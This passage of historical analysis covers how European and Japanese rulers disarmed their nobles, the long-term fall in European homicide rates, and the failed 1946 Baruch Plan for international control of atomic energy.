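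The last of these feuds ended in 1567, 72 years after the ban, with the execution of the knight Wilhelm von Grumbach. *The decline of the feud* (Zmora, 1998) quotes a 1574 report by the imperial adviser Lazarus von Schwendi, who attributed the decline in feuding mostly to schools, printed books and better manners. The sociologist Norbert Elias later made this explanation famous.

Carroll instead credits a boom in lawsuits, and doubts that the decline extended beyond the nobility, since peasants went on feuding. He also rejects Zmora's argument from evolutionary psychology that men feuded because they were competing for wives. Carroll points out that men in Saxony wanted wives just as much as men in Franconia, but Saxony was less violent.

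### England: a fine for every follower

English kings tried to reduce the number of men a lord could call on. Lords "retained" men by giving them a fee or a badge in return for service, and these men could intimidate a jury or join a private army. A statute of 1468 banned the practice except for household servants, officials and legal advisers, but it left a loophole for "lawful service." Under Henry VII, a stricter act of 1504 set a fine of £5 a month for each man retained, offered rewards to informers, and let the king license exceptions.

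In 1507 a court convicted Lord Bergavenny of retaining 471 men for 30 months. At £5 per man per month, the fine was £70,650, far more than he could pay. Henry agreed to take £5,000 over ten years but could demand the rest if Bergavenny caused trouble. He usually controlled nobles through debts like this. The historian J. R. Lander found that 46 or 47 of the 62 noble families he counted during the reign were at some point at the king's mercy through bonds, confiscations or similar threats.

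The Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and senior judges, dealt with riots and corrupt juries. It sat without a jury, so a lord could not win by frightening local jurors. It could fine and imprison but not execute. Most of its cases were private suits, and landowners often accused each other of riot to get a property dispute heard there. The court therefore gave them another way to pursue their quarrels, as the Imperial Chamber Court did in Germany.

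The Crown slowed the change by continuing to license lords to keep retainers, since it had no standing army and needed lords to bring soldiers to its wars. In *The Crisis of the Aristocracy* (1965), the historian Lawrence Stone showed that private stocks of arms lasted well into Elizabeth I's reign. The Earl of Leicester had weapons for several hundred men at Kenilworth Castle in the 1580s. Over the next few decades such armories shrank or rusted, and nobles kept fewer followers. Stone also estimated that three quarters of English peers had served in war in the 1540s, but only about a quarter by 1576 and a fifth in the early seventeenth century. When the Earl of Essex rebelled in London in 1601, he had perhaps 300 men, and the revolt collapsed within a day.

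Nobles received offices at court, pensions, trading privileges, and land that Henry VIII had taken from the monasteries. Parliament repealed the laws against retaining in 1628, apparently because few people thought they were needed. Civil war broke out 14 years later with nobles among the leaders of both sides, but they raised troops mostly in the name of the king or Parliament. The laws had not prevented civil war, but they had made it harder for a lord to fight on his own behalf.

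### France: castles and duels

In July 1626, after the discovery of a noble conspiracy, Louis XIII ordered the demolition of fortifications that did not protect a frontier. Many towns welcomed the order, because garrisons in nearby castles had robbed them during the Wars of Religion (1562–98). Royal commissioners supervised the work and local people did much of it. Owners could often keep the house if they gave up the towers and walls. The demolition proceeded unevenly and took years.

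The demolitions did not prevent the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653, when Louis XIV was a child. Judges in Paris began it, and great nobles joined. The Prince of Condé, the king's cousin and best general, had little need of a castle because he was a provincial governor with regiments loyal to him and, later, an alliance with Spain. The demolitions had mostly disarmed local lords, while the most powerful nobles drew their strength from the royal army and government.

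After the Fronde, the Crown tightened its control of regiments and fortresses, and officials called intendants reported from the provinces. In 1665 a special court went to the mountainous region of Auvergne to try nobles who had terrorized their neighbors. It passed more than 300 death sentences but carried out fewer than 30, because most of the condemned had fled. The Crown rewarded nobles who cooperated. Louis pardoned Condé in 1659 and later gave him an army to command, and others got pensions, posts at court, or officers' commissions. The historian William Beik found that in Languedoc much of the tax money raised in the king's name went to the province's own notables.

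Dueling was harder to stop than private war because it needed only two men and a field. A French royal official estimated in 1607 that duels had killed 4,000 gentlemen in 18 years, about 220 a year, but nobody can verify this figure. Louis XIII issued a severe edict against dueling in 1626. A year later the Count of Bouteville, who had already fought about 20 duels, defied it by fighting in a square in the middle of Paris, and the king had him beheaded. Louis XIV issued more edicts and had the marshals of France, his senior commanders, judge disputes over honor so that a gentleman could get an apology without fighting. Duels became rarer and more secretive, but Frenchmen still fought them in the nineteenth century.

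England had the same problem on a smaller scale. Stone counted 5 duels and challenges in letters and newsletters from the 1580s, and 33 from the 1610s. Better reporting could explain some of the increase. If duels replaced brawls between bands of followers, they may have reduced deaths while making the violence more conspicuous.

### Japan: swords, castles and hostages

From 1585 the warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered lords in one region after another to stop fighting and accept his ruling on their borders. Unlike Maximilian, he had an army to enforce his orders. When the Hōjō family seized a castle he had awarded to a rival, he besieged them with about 200,000 men in 1590 and took their lands.

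In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi forbade farmers to own swords, bows, spears or guns, and promised to use the metal for nails and clamps in a great statue of the Buddha. The lords carried out this sword hunt and sent him the results. One district in Kaga province delivered 3,973 items, including 1,073 swords and 160 spears but no guns, so the villagers were probably hiding some guns. Many villages later kept guns openly to protect their crops from animals. The hunt still made rebellion harder and helped to separate farmers from warriors, who increasingly lived in castle towns on their lord's pay.

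The Tokugawa family, who took power after a battle in 1600, disarmed the lords more directly. In 1615, after destroying Hideyoshi's heir at Osaka Castle, they limited each domain to one castle and banned new ones. By a common estimate, the number of castles fell from about 3,000 to 170. Lords needed permission even for repairs. In 1619 Fukushima Masanori, one of the greatest lords, lost most of his lands because he had repaired flood damage to his castle without approval.

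From 1635 most lords also had to spend every other year in Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital. Their wives and heirs lived there permanently, in effect as hostages. The shogun could see at once whether a lord had arrived. Travel and the mansions in Edo often took at least half of a domain's cash income, which left less for soldiers. In return, a lord governed his domain, passed it to his heir, and paid the shogun no regular tax.

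### How many nobles died in battle

Digitized family trees allow a rough estimate of how many European nobles died in battle between 800 and 1800. They include 115,650 people who lived past 20. The records rarely give a cause of death, but a battle kills many people on the same day, so an unlikely number of deaths on one date suggests violence. In a year with 100 recorded deaths, three will usually fall on the same date by chance, but four will do so less than one time in ten. A date with four deaths in such a year would therefore count as a probable battle.

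By this method, about 30% of noblemen died in battle before 1550 and less than 5% afterward. The decline lengthened noblemen's adult lives by about two years on average. Plague can also kill many people at once, but it was still common when the share of battle deaths fell. The sample is a more serious limitation because it comes mostly from England and northwestern Europe and includes no Japanese nobles.

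The method also misses most of the violence that the bans on feuding and dueling were meant to stop, because a duel or an ambush usually kills one nobleman at a time and leaves no cluster of deaths. The figures are good evidence that nobles stopped dying in large battles, but they don't show that kings had made them peaceful at home. Nobles still went to war after 1550, but armies relied more on infantry and artillery, and nobles increasingly served as officers behind the front line.

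### Testing the explanations

The table measures how long each ruler took, from an important early order to the last major armed challenge by nobles acting for themselves.

| Country | Order | Last major challenge | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Ban on feuds, 1495 | Grumbach's feud, ended 1567 | 72 |
| England | Ban on retaining, 1468 | Essex's revolt, 1601 | 133 |
| France | Demolition of castles, 1626 | The Fronde, ended 1653 | 27 |
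| Japan | Orders to stop fighting, 1585 | Siege of Osaka, 1615 | 30 |

The starting dates are debatable. Disarming France's nobles took about 400 years if the process began with the first royal bans on private war in the 1250s. In France and Japan, the final orders came from rulers who already had large armies, so the shorter times are not evidence of better laws.

Artillery, the most popular explanation for the disarming of nobles, gave an advantage to whoever was richest, but someone still had to decide to use it against the lords. Cannon broke knights' castles in 1523, and only princes, cities and leagues could afford many of them. But German princes had owned cannon for decades while feuds were increasing. Richelieu and the Tokugawa would also have had little reason to demolish castles that were already useless.

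Courts explain the timing in Germany fairly well, since noble feuds declined as litigation grew, but the League's campaign came at the same time and could also explain the decline. In England, landowners clearly used the Star Chamber to attack their rivals. Japan fits less well. Lords could ask the shogun to settle a border, but many Japanese authorities punished both sides in a fight among warriors, regardless of who was right. That rule spared them the work of finding out who had started the fight and gave a man who was attacked a reason not to hit back. Since it deterred fighting without offering much justice, a court that nobles trusted was helpful but not essential.

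Rulers in all four countries let nobles keep much of their wealth and status. Watts writes that historians no longer see states as inherently opposed to aristocratic power, and that states grew partly by incorporating nobles. Rewards alone did not prevent rebellion. Condé had enormous wealth and high office when he rebelled. Rewards seem to have worked once rebellion looked hopeless, because a noble could then only lose by fighting.

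Exhaustion can explain why people accepted strong rulers in England after 1487 and in Japan after 1615. It did not last in France, where the Fronde began 50 years after the Wars of Religion ended, and it does not fit Germany, which had no comparable civil war just before 1495. Of the four explanations, the overwhelming force of a ruler or league and the rewards for those who submitted come closest to fitting every case. Courts made the change easier to accept.

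A different objection is that rulers only moved the violence elsewhere. Maximilian justified the Perpetual Peace by the need to fight the Turks. The French army grew from at most 80,000 men in the 1550s to over 300,000 in the 1690s, and nobles led it. Two years after defeating the Hōjō, Hideyoshi sent about 158,000 men to invade Korea, in a war that devastated the country. The German princes disarmed the knights but kept their own armies, which they used in the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). That war killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's people, mostly through hunger and disease, far more than a knight with 30 horsemen could have killed.

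Japan after 1598 is the best evidence that internal peace doesn't require foreign war. The Tokugawa fought almost no one abroad and kept the lords from fighting each other for more than two centuries. But they never took away the lords' armies. In 1862 a weakened shogunate relaxed the rule on attendance in Edo and let the hostages go home. Within six years, the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū used their own troops to overthrow the shogunate.

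## The fall of homicide in western Europe

Kings ended private war by disarming their nobles, but most medieval killings began as quarrels between men who knew each other. Two of the 145 London homicides that royal judges reviewed in 1278 started over a game of chess. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collects about 390 estimates of European homicide rates from before governments kept statistics. On average, the rate fell from 32 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries to 1.4 in the twentieth. The best-known explanation adds a theory of personality to Hobbes's argument about power.

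### Elias's civilizing process

The German sociologist Norbert Elias developed this explanation in *The Civilizing Process* in the 1930s. He started with medieval knights, who lived by fighting and had little reason to restrain themselves. Kings then took control of force, most completely in the absolute monarchies of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Nobles could no longer gain land by war, so they had to seek favor at court, where losing their temper could ruin them.

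Trade was growing too, so people came to depend on others they barely knew. A miller who sells flour to a distant city needs carters, merchants and bakers to keep dealing with him. If he stabs one of them, he loses more than a farmer who eats his own grain would. As these chains of dependence grew longer, people who planned ahead and stayed calm did better.

Courtiers developed elaborate manners, and other classes gradually copied them. At first people restrained themselves because others could punish them. Over generations this restraint became a habit that people kept even when nobody was watching. Elias thought this made the average person less impulsive.

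The theory makes one claim about institutions and one about personality, and either could be true without the other. The first is that people attack each other less where a state punishes attackers and trade makes peace profitable. Hobbes could have accepted this, since his subjects stay as quarrelsome as ever but have more to lose by fighting. The second is that people themselves become more self-controlled, so they would stay fairly peaceful for a while even if the police disappeared. Nobody can measure the self-control of people who died centuries ago. Modern studies find that violent offenders tend to be impulsive, but that is a difference between individuals in one society, and average self-control could still have stayed the same for centuries.

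Killings outside the family fell much more than killings within it, which is indirect evidence about why homicide declined. In Eisner's figures for England, killings within the family made up 2 to 8% of homicides in the early fourteenth century, when the total rate was about 35 per 100,000, and 55% in the 1850s and 1860s, when the total rate was about 1. The rate of killings outside the family therefore fell about seventyfold, while the rate within it fell by between a fifth and four fifths. This difference is easier to explain if men stopped fighting in public to defend their honor than if people simply gained self-control, which we would expect to reduce both kinds of killing by about the same proportion.

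The evidence is better for Elias's view that the upper classes changed first. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, nobles were about 4% of the population and committed 4% of the murders, but 22% of the recorded assaults and 20% of the rapes. In Amsterdam, wealthy churchgoers gave up violence after about 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. In late eighteenth-century Sardinia, which was still very violent, nobles killed people at about the same rate as other islanders.

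### Where and when the rates fell

The table gives Eisner's average number of homicides per 100,000 people a year. An asterisk marks an average based on fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
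| 1600–49 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1700–49 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1800–24 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1875–99 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–74 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

England and the Low Countries seem to have become less violent first, though hardly any usable English records survive from about 1350 to 1559. Swedish towns were still very violent in 1600, but their homicide rates began to fall in about 1620, and by 1754 the national rate was 1.3 per 100,000 people a year. In Italy the steepest fall came after the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1880–84 the district of Palermo still had 45 homicides per 100,000 people a year, while the district of Milan had fewer than 4.

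Homicide then rose across most of western Europe from the 1950s to the early 1990s, even though doctors were saving more of the wounded. States had not become noticeably weaker in those decades, so the rise is hard to explain by state power alone. Eisner's later article *Modernity Strikes Back?* suggests that changing ideals of how to live may explain both this rise and the fall before it.

### From a coroner's roll to a rate

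In medieval England, officials called coroners held inquests into suspicious deaths and recorded who had killed whom. To estimate the homicide rate, historians count the homicides and divide by the population. The 145 London cases of 1278 had built up over 25 years, an average of about 5.8 a year. If London had 40,000 people, the annual rate was about 15 per 100,000, but if it had 60,000, the rate was under 10. Nobody took a census, so historians often have to multiply a count of households by a guess at the average household size. Rates for small towns are also unstable, because one more killing a year in a town of 6,000 people raises the rate by about 17 per 100,000.

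*Hard numbers?*, by Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, reexamined the estimates in Eisner's database and found many of them unreliable. One historian calculated a rate of 110 for Oxford from four years of coroners' rolls in the 1340s. He had rolls for six years but dropped the first and last, which had fewer killings, because he thought the records were incomplete. Another historian left out the years in which Nuremberg's records listed no killings. Counting those years lowers the city's rate from at least 20 to about 7.5. In Sussex, a newer estimate of the late sixteenth-century population reduced the homicide rate from 10.1 to 3.0.

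Defenders of the series reply that random errors should roughly cancel out, and that early courts caught only a small share of killers, so the true fall was probably larger than the recorded one. Schwerhoff and colleagues answer that the errors aren't random, because historians have tended to trust high counts from medieval records and attribute low ones to missing records. This is a strong objection to the highest medieval figures, but the critics accept that violence seems to have declined in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in several well-documented places, including London, Stockholm and Frankfurt.

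The historian Randolph Roth also dates the fall to about that time. In *Civilization Thesis*, a working draft, Roth (2009) points out that historians used coroners' inquests for medieval England but mostly indictments for the sixteenth century. Indictments omit killings with no known suspect, and the county records omit towns that had their own courts. After allowing for these omissions, Roth estimates that England had 15 to 20 homicides per 100,000 people in about 1600, much as it had in about 1300. On this estimate, England did not become peaceful under the Tudors, although the table suggests that it did.

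Better wound care accounts for some of the difference between medieval and modern homicide rates. In seventeenth-century Castile, 37% of homicide victims died at once and another third within a day. Modern medicine could have saved most of the remaining 30%, and some of those who died within hours. Roth thinks that three in four of the people killed before 1850 would probably survive today. Reducing the medieval average of 32 by three quarters gives 8, which is still almost six times the twentieth-century rate. Most historians think medicine did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, so it can't explain the earlier part of the fall, including the drop from 11 in the seventeenth century to about 3 in the eighteenth.

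### Killings outside the series

Some historians object more broadly to the idea that a violent past gave way to a peaceful present. They replied to Pinker in *The Darker Angels of Our Nature*, a collection edited by Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale. According to *Review of The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (Lancaster, 2024), Sara Butler argues that people blame the Middle Ages for cruelties that came later. England, for example, introduced flogging as a punishment under Henry VIII. Dag Lindström points out that most of the surviving medieval evidence comes from towns, which may have been more violent than the countryside.

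Caroline Elkins writes in the same book about British colonial violence in the twentieth century, which Pinker largely ignored and which homicide rates for England do not include. By the official count, British forces killed more than 11,000 rebels in Kenya in the 1950s, several times the number of homicides in England and Wales over the same years. Another chapter discusses Nazi Germany, where individuals committed fewer homicides while the government was carrying out the Holocaust. These cases show that a low homicide rate is poor evidence that a state kills few people, but they do not refute the fall in homicide, since killings between private citizens can decline whatever their government does.

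The series also excludes deaths in war. Pinker argued that war between great powers has become rare since 1945. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb disputed the evidence for such a trend. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, and they are so infrequent that a long gap between them is unremarkable. If wars as deadly as the world wars broke out at random, at a constant rate of about one a century, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 45%. National homicide statistics are much more informative about trends because they count many separate killings every year, and no single killing changes the total much.

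### Students and townspeople in Oxford

Fourteenth-century Oxford shows how common homicide could be when the law treated some killers leniently. *Spatial Dynamics of Homicide in Medieval English Cities* (Eisner, Brown and colleagues, 2025) maps 355 homicides from coroners' inquests in London, York and Oxford. Most happened in the evening or on weekends, and they clustered in markets, squares and main streets. *Broken Skulls and the State!* reports that the study estimated 20 to 30 homicides per 100,000 people a year in London and York, and 90 to 100 in Oxford.

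Oxford had about 6,000 inhabitants, so its rate represents five or six killings a year. The Independent reported an earlier estimate from the same project of 60 to 75, based on a population of about 7,000. The same number of killings in a population of 6,000 would give a rate of 70 to 88. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but Oxford was the most violent of the three cities on either estimate.

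National Geographic's *What made Oxford's medieval students so murderous?* explains that the church funded the university, so every student counted as a churchman of the lowest rank. A student who killed someone could plead "benefit of clergy" to escape execution under the common law, and church courts tended to impose a penance or a fine instead. This made F small in the game of attack. The chance of arrest was also lower in Oxford than in York, and highest in London.

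According to the University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps*, the coroners identified 75% of Oxford's killers with a known background, and 72% of the victims, as *clericus*, a term for members of the university. The university had perhaps 1,500 students. If they committed three quarters of Oxford's 5.5 killings a year, their rate was about 275 per 100,000. The town's other 4,500 people would have killed at a rate of about 30, much like people in London or York. So nearly all of Oxford's extra violence seems to have come from the university.

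Legal privilege was only one of the reasons. Brown and Eisner, two of the researchers, describe the students as armed young men of 14 to 21, many of them far from home. Students from the north and south of England formed rival groups that fought in the streets. Young men are more violent than other people almost everywhere. If young men made up an eighth of London's population and committed half its killings, their rate would have been about 100 per 100,000, more than a third of the Oxford students' rate. Privilege, weapons and rivalry could each explain part of the remaining difference.

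The comparison supports the idea that people kill more when they expect little punishment, but it doesn't show how much more. To find out, we would need a similar group of students who were subject to the common law. We also shouldn't expect too much from arrests alone, because London had the best arrest record of the three cities and its people still killed each other many times as often as people in modern England do.

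### Courts, trust and the strength of the state

Eisner finds that homicide did not decline first where states were strongest, which counts against the idea that state power caused the fall. The Dutch provinces and cities formed a loose association without a strong central government, and England had few officials and a small army, yet both became peaceful early. Italian cities had large police forces, with one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, and stayed violent. Rulers all over Europe also executed people in public, but Eisner knows of no historian who thinks this did much to reduce crime.

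How courts treated killers may be a better measure of what states did than the number of policemen and soldiers. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter," so he paid the victim's family and remained respectable. Icelanders and the Enga settled killings in much the same way. Between 1480 and 1530, after long disputes, Zurich stopped accepting honor as a defense. Judges elsewhere on the continent also took homicide cases away from families in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and began to punish killers as criminals.

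The timing fits some countries fairly well. Between 1614 and 1634, Sweden set up courts of appeal to review death sentences, just as homicide began to fall in its towns. Some historians of Sweden see no increase in state intervention at the time and give more credit to the Lutheran church's teaching about sin. Protestantism could help to explain why the north became peaceful before Italy, but it can't be the whole explanation, because recorded homicides also fell in Catholic Brussels, from about 20 per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to 4 or 5 in the seventeenth.

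*Yes We Can* (Roth, 2011) emphasizes what people believe about their government and each other. Fewer unrelated adults kill each other when people think the government is legitimate and stable, feel they belong together, and accept their place in society. In New England, the homicide rate fell from 7–9 per 100,000 adults in the mid-seventeenth century to 1–2 after 1693. Courts and policing had not improved, and most citizens had weapons, so a society could have little homicide without a monopoly of force.

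Roth also predicted that the American Revolution would increase homicide in the backcountry of Georgia and South Carolina, where it was a civil war, but not in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley, which stayed politically stable. He then checked local archives, and both predictions were correct. In France, homicide rose during each political crisis of the nineteenth century, even in Corsica, where the additional deaths came from feuds and affairs of honor.

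Roth's English example is less convincing. He says homicide fell suddenly by half after Parliament gave more men the vote in 1867, and by half again after it did so in 1884. Eisner's averages for England fall more gradually, from 1.6 in 1850–74 to 1.3 in 1875–99 and 0.8 in 1900–24. The sudden drops may have been limited to killings outside the family, which Roth studies separately.

The effects of trust and enforcement are hard to separate. A revolution closes courts and also destroys people's faith in the government. In calmer times, witnesses who trust the authorities come forward and jurors are readier to convict, so punishment becomes more likely even without more police. Trust can also grow out of war with outsiders. New England's colonists became more united partly through wars against Native Americans and the French, much as Richard Alexander's theory of peace within groups would predict.

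Murphy's *Are Strong States Key to Reducing Violence?* tests Pinker's claim that strong states were a key reason violence fell, but not whether it fell. Pinker thought anthropologists rarely documented the link with numbers because it was so obvious. The link needs testing, but comparing modern countries can settle only part of the question, because countries with strong states today also tend to be rich and have good hospitals. Sweden in 1650 was not rich and did not have good hospitals.

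The state probably explains a good part of the fall in homicide between about 1600 and 1800, mainly because courts replaced revenge and stopped excusing men who killed for honor. Nobody has measured how much it explains. Force alone seems to have achieved much less. In the late sixteenth century, the authorities in Rome required surgeons to report every suspicious wound, but by Eisner's estimate the city still had 30 to 70 homicides per 100,000 people a year.

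## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

States that had pacified their own subjects still fought one another, and by 1945 one of them could destroy a city with a single bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country, including its own. Such proposals rely on the domestic analogy, the inference that states need a common power over them for the same reasons individuals do.

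### Do states need a Leviathan?

Hobbes compared kings to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed at each other, with forts, guns and spies along their borders. Yet he never called for a ruler over the kings. He thought their rivalry did not cause the misery that people suffer without a government, because a king who guards his frontier also protects his subjects' work.

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull took this further in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Hobbes's individuals have to fear even the weakest neighbor, who could kill them in their sleep. Bull pointed out that a large state had never been easy to destroy in a single attack. States are also very unequal, so a few great powers can keep some order among the rest. Even without a government over them, states sign treaties, exchange ambassadors and combine against any state that grows too strong. Bull accepted that nuclear weapons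 had weakened his point about vulnerability, because a single attack might now decide a war.

In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that people and states fight partly to be recognized as equals, and that those denied recognition keep resisting. As weapons become more destructive, even weak resisters become too dangerous to ignore. Wendt expected this pressure to produce a worldwide monopoly of force within a century or two. A conqueror could also use the same weapons to build a world empire. Wendt replied that such an empire would be unstable, but unstable empires have lasted for centuries.

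In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that unrestrained armed states and a ruler nobody can restrain both endanger people. He preferred an arrangement in which the members bind each other. His main example was the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the member states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. He thought nuclear weapons had made similar restraints necessary worldwide. His example ended in a civil war that killed some 700,000 people, so mutual restraint can fail badly when the members disagree about something as basic as slavery.

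### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the State Department, asked five consultants to study how to control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the government's Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main scientific thinker. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

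The consultants first considered a treaty in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check on them. But a reactor can produce both power and plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its operators intended. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few able people would want the job, and people everywhere would resent the prying. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fail to recognize a new kind of factory. Each country's fear that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too, as in Hobbes's account of diffidence.

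As a hypothetical example, suppose one of 50 national plants is secretly making bomb material. If inspectors have an 80% chance of spotting the cheat and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each honest plant, they will raise an average of about five false alarms and 0.8 true ones. Only about one alarm in seven would be real, and few governments would risk a war over an alarm that is probably false.

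Barnard and colleagues proposed to make dangerous atomic activities illegal for any country. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use small research reactors and radioactive tracers, with a license where necessary. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be in violation, whatever they planned to do with the ore. In terms of the game of attack, this would raise the chance of catching a violator and lower the chance of accusing an innocent country.

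The Authority would have had no army beyond perhaps a token guard. Its plants and stockpiles would have been spread among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others could seize those on theirs. This is closer to Deudney's mutual restraint than to a Leviathan, because the final safeguard was a balance of power between states.

The plan also depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in material that the consultants thought would make it useless for bombs. The Authority could then lease the fuel to countries for power stations. The consultants knew that a skilled country could remove the added material, but thought it would take two or three years to turn stolen fuel into a few weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes denaturing as a speculative fix that later experience did not support. Without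 it, the Authority would have had to run many more of the world's power reactors or accept much more risk.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he revised the proposal before presenting it to the 12-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role and called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violations such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants.

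Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five great powers could veto a punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate. But the Soviet Union had made the veto a major condition of joining the United Nations, and most UN members sided with the Americans.

Acheson and the commentator Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to focus on the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and if they were unwilling to fight, abolishing the veto wouldn't help. The domestic analogy is weakest here, because a king could hang a robber at little risk to anyone else, while punishing the Soviet Union could have meant another world war, in which the enforcers would also have suffered greatly.

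### Who would disarm first

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation, calls the proposal unilateral American disarmament with no international check. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later told the Commission that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he said inspection was overrated.

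Baruch proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the controls were working. The Authority's first task would be a worldwide survey of uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to let foreigners in years before the United States gave up its weapons.

Each side wanted the other to go first, and dividing the exchange into stages was supposed to solve this. Suppose each side has an advantage worth 100 to it, removing that advantage is worth 100 to the other side, and a completed agreement brings both a further 20. If the Soviet Union gives up its advantage all at once, the Americans can stop there, keeping their 100 and losing only the 20. But if the two sides trade in ten steps of 10, a side that stops at any step saves only 10 and loses the 20, so both have reason to continue.

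A country can give up bombs in steps like these, but it is harder to give up secrecy gradually. The Soviet Union relied on the Americans not knowing where its factories were. Once surveyors had found them, the Soviets could not make their locations secret again, while the Americans would still know how to build bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Russians had only two cards, their uranium resources and the state of their research, and that the plan asked them to show both before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. The Americans had a similar but smaller worry about sharing information. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan could save a capable country up to a year on a five-year bomb program.

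### The vote, and why the plan failed

On December 30, 1946, the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approval had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes could each have been enough to make the plan fail. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. American forces were shrinking, and many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe. They were also not very worried about an arms race. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to catch up quickly, but it tested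 a bomb in 1949.

The Soviet Union did come to accept some international inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding it to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin agreed. In June 1947 Gromyko offered periodic inspections of nationally owned mines and plants, with special investigations where inspectors suspected a violation. Goldschmidt thinks a universal treaty along these lines could probably have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. He writes that Western experts were by then so convinced of the case for international ownership that they rejected the alternative.

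This seems too hopeful. Stalin's bomb program was well under way, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The cables are consistent with a Soviet government that wanted to look reasonable while it caught up. A less theatrical negotiator than Baruch might have kept the talks friendlier, but he probably could not have offered the Soviet Union enough security to give up its program.

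### Inspection after all

An arms race followed, as the consultants had feared. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The United States and the Soviet Union came to rely on deterrence, in which each side keeps enough weapons safe from a first strike to destroy the attacker in return. Deterrence works somewhat like a feud, since the victim punishes the attacker and no judge stands above the two sides. It also depends on neither side mistaking an innocent act for an attack. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

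For countries without nuclear weapons, governments settled on roughly the system that Acheson's consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own their mines or reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Those five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith but accepted no deadline. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspection.

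The consultants were right about the weakness of inspection. In the 1980s Iraq worked secretly on a bomb while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. But the consultants also saw no prospect of security while countries could produce bomb material themselves, and this was too pessimistic. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Inspection is only part of the reason, because many of the countries that could have built a bomb were under American protection and had less need of one.

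Limits on the countries that do have nuclear weapons are much weaker. Treaties and unilateral cuts helped reduce the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding limit. China has never accepted a binding limit on its arsenal and is expanding it.

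### Partial suppression, managed rivalry

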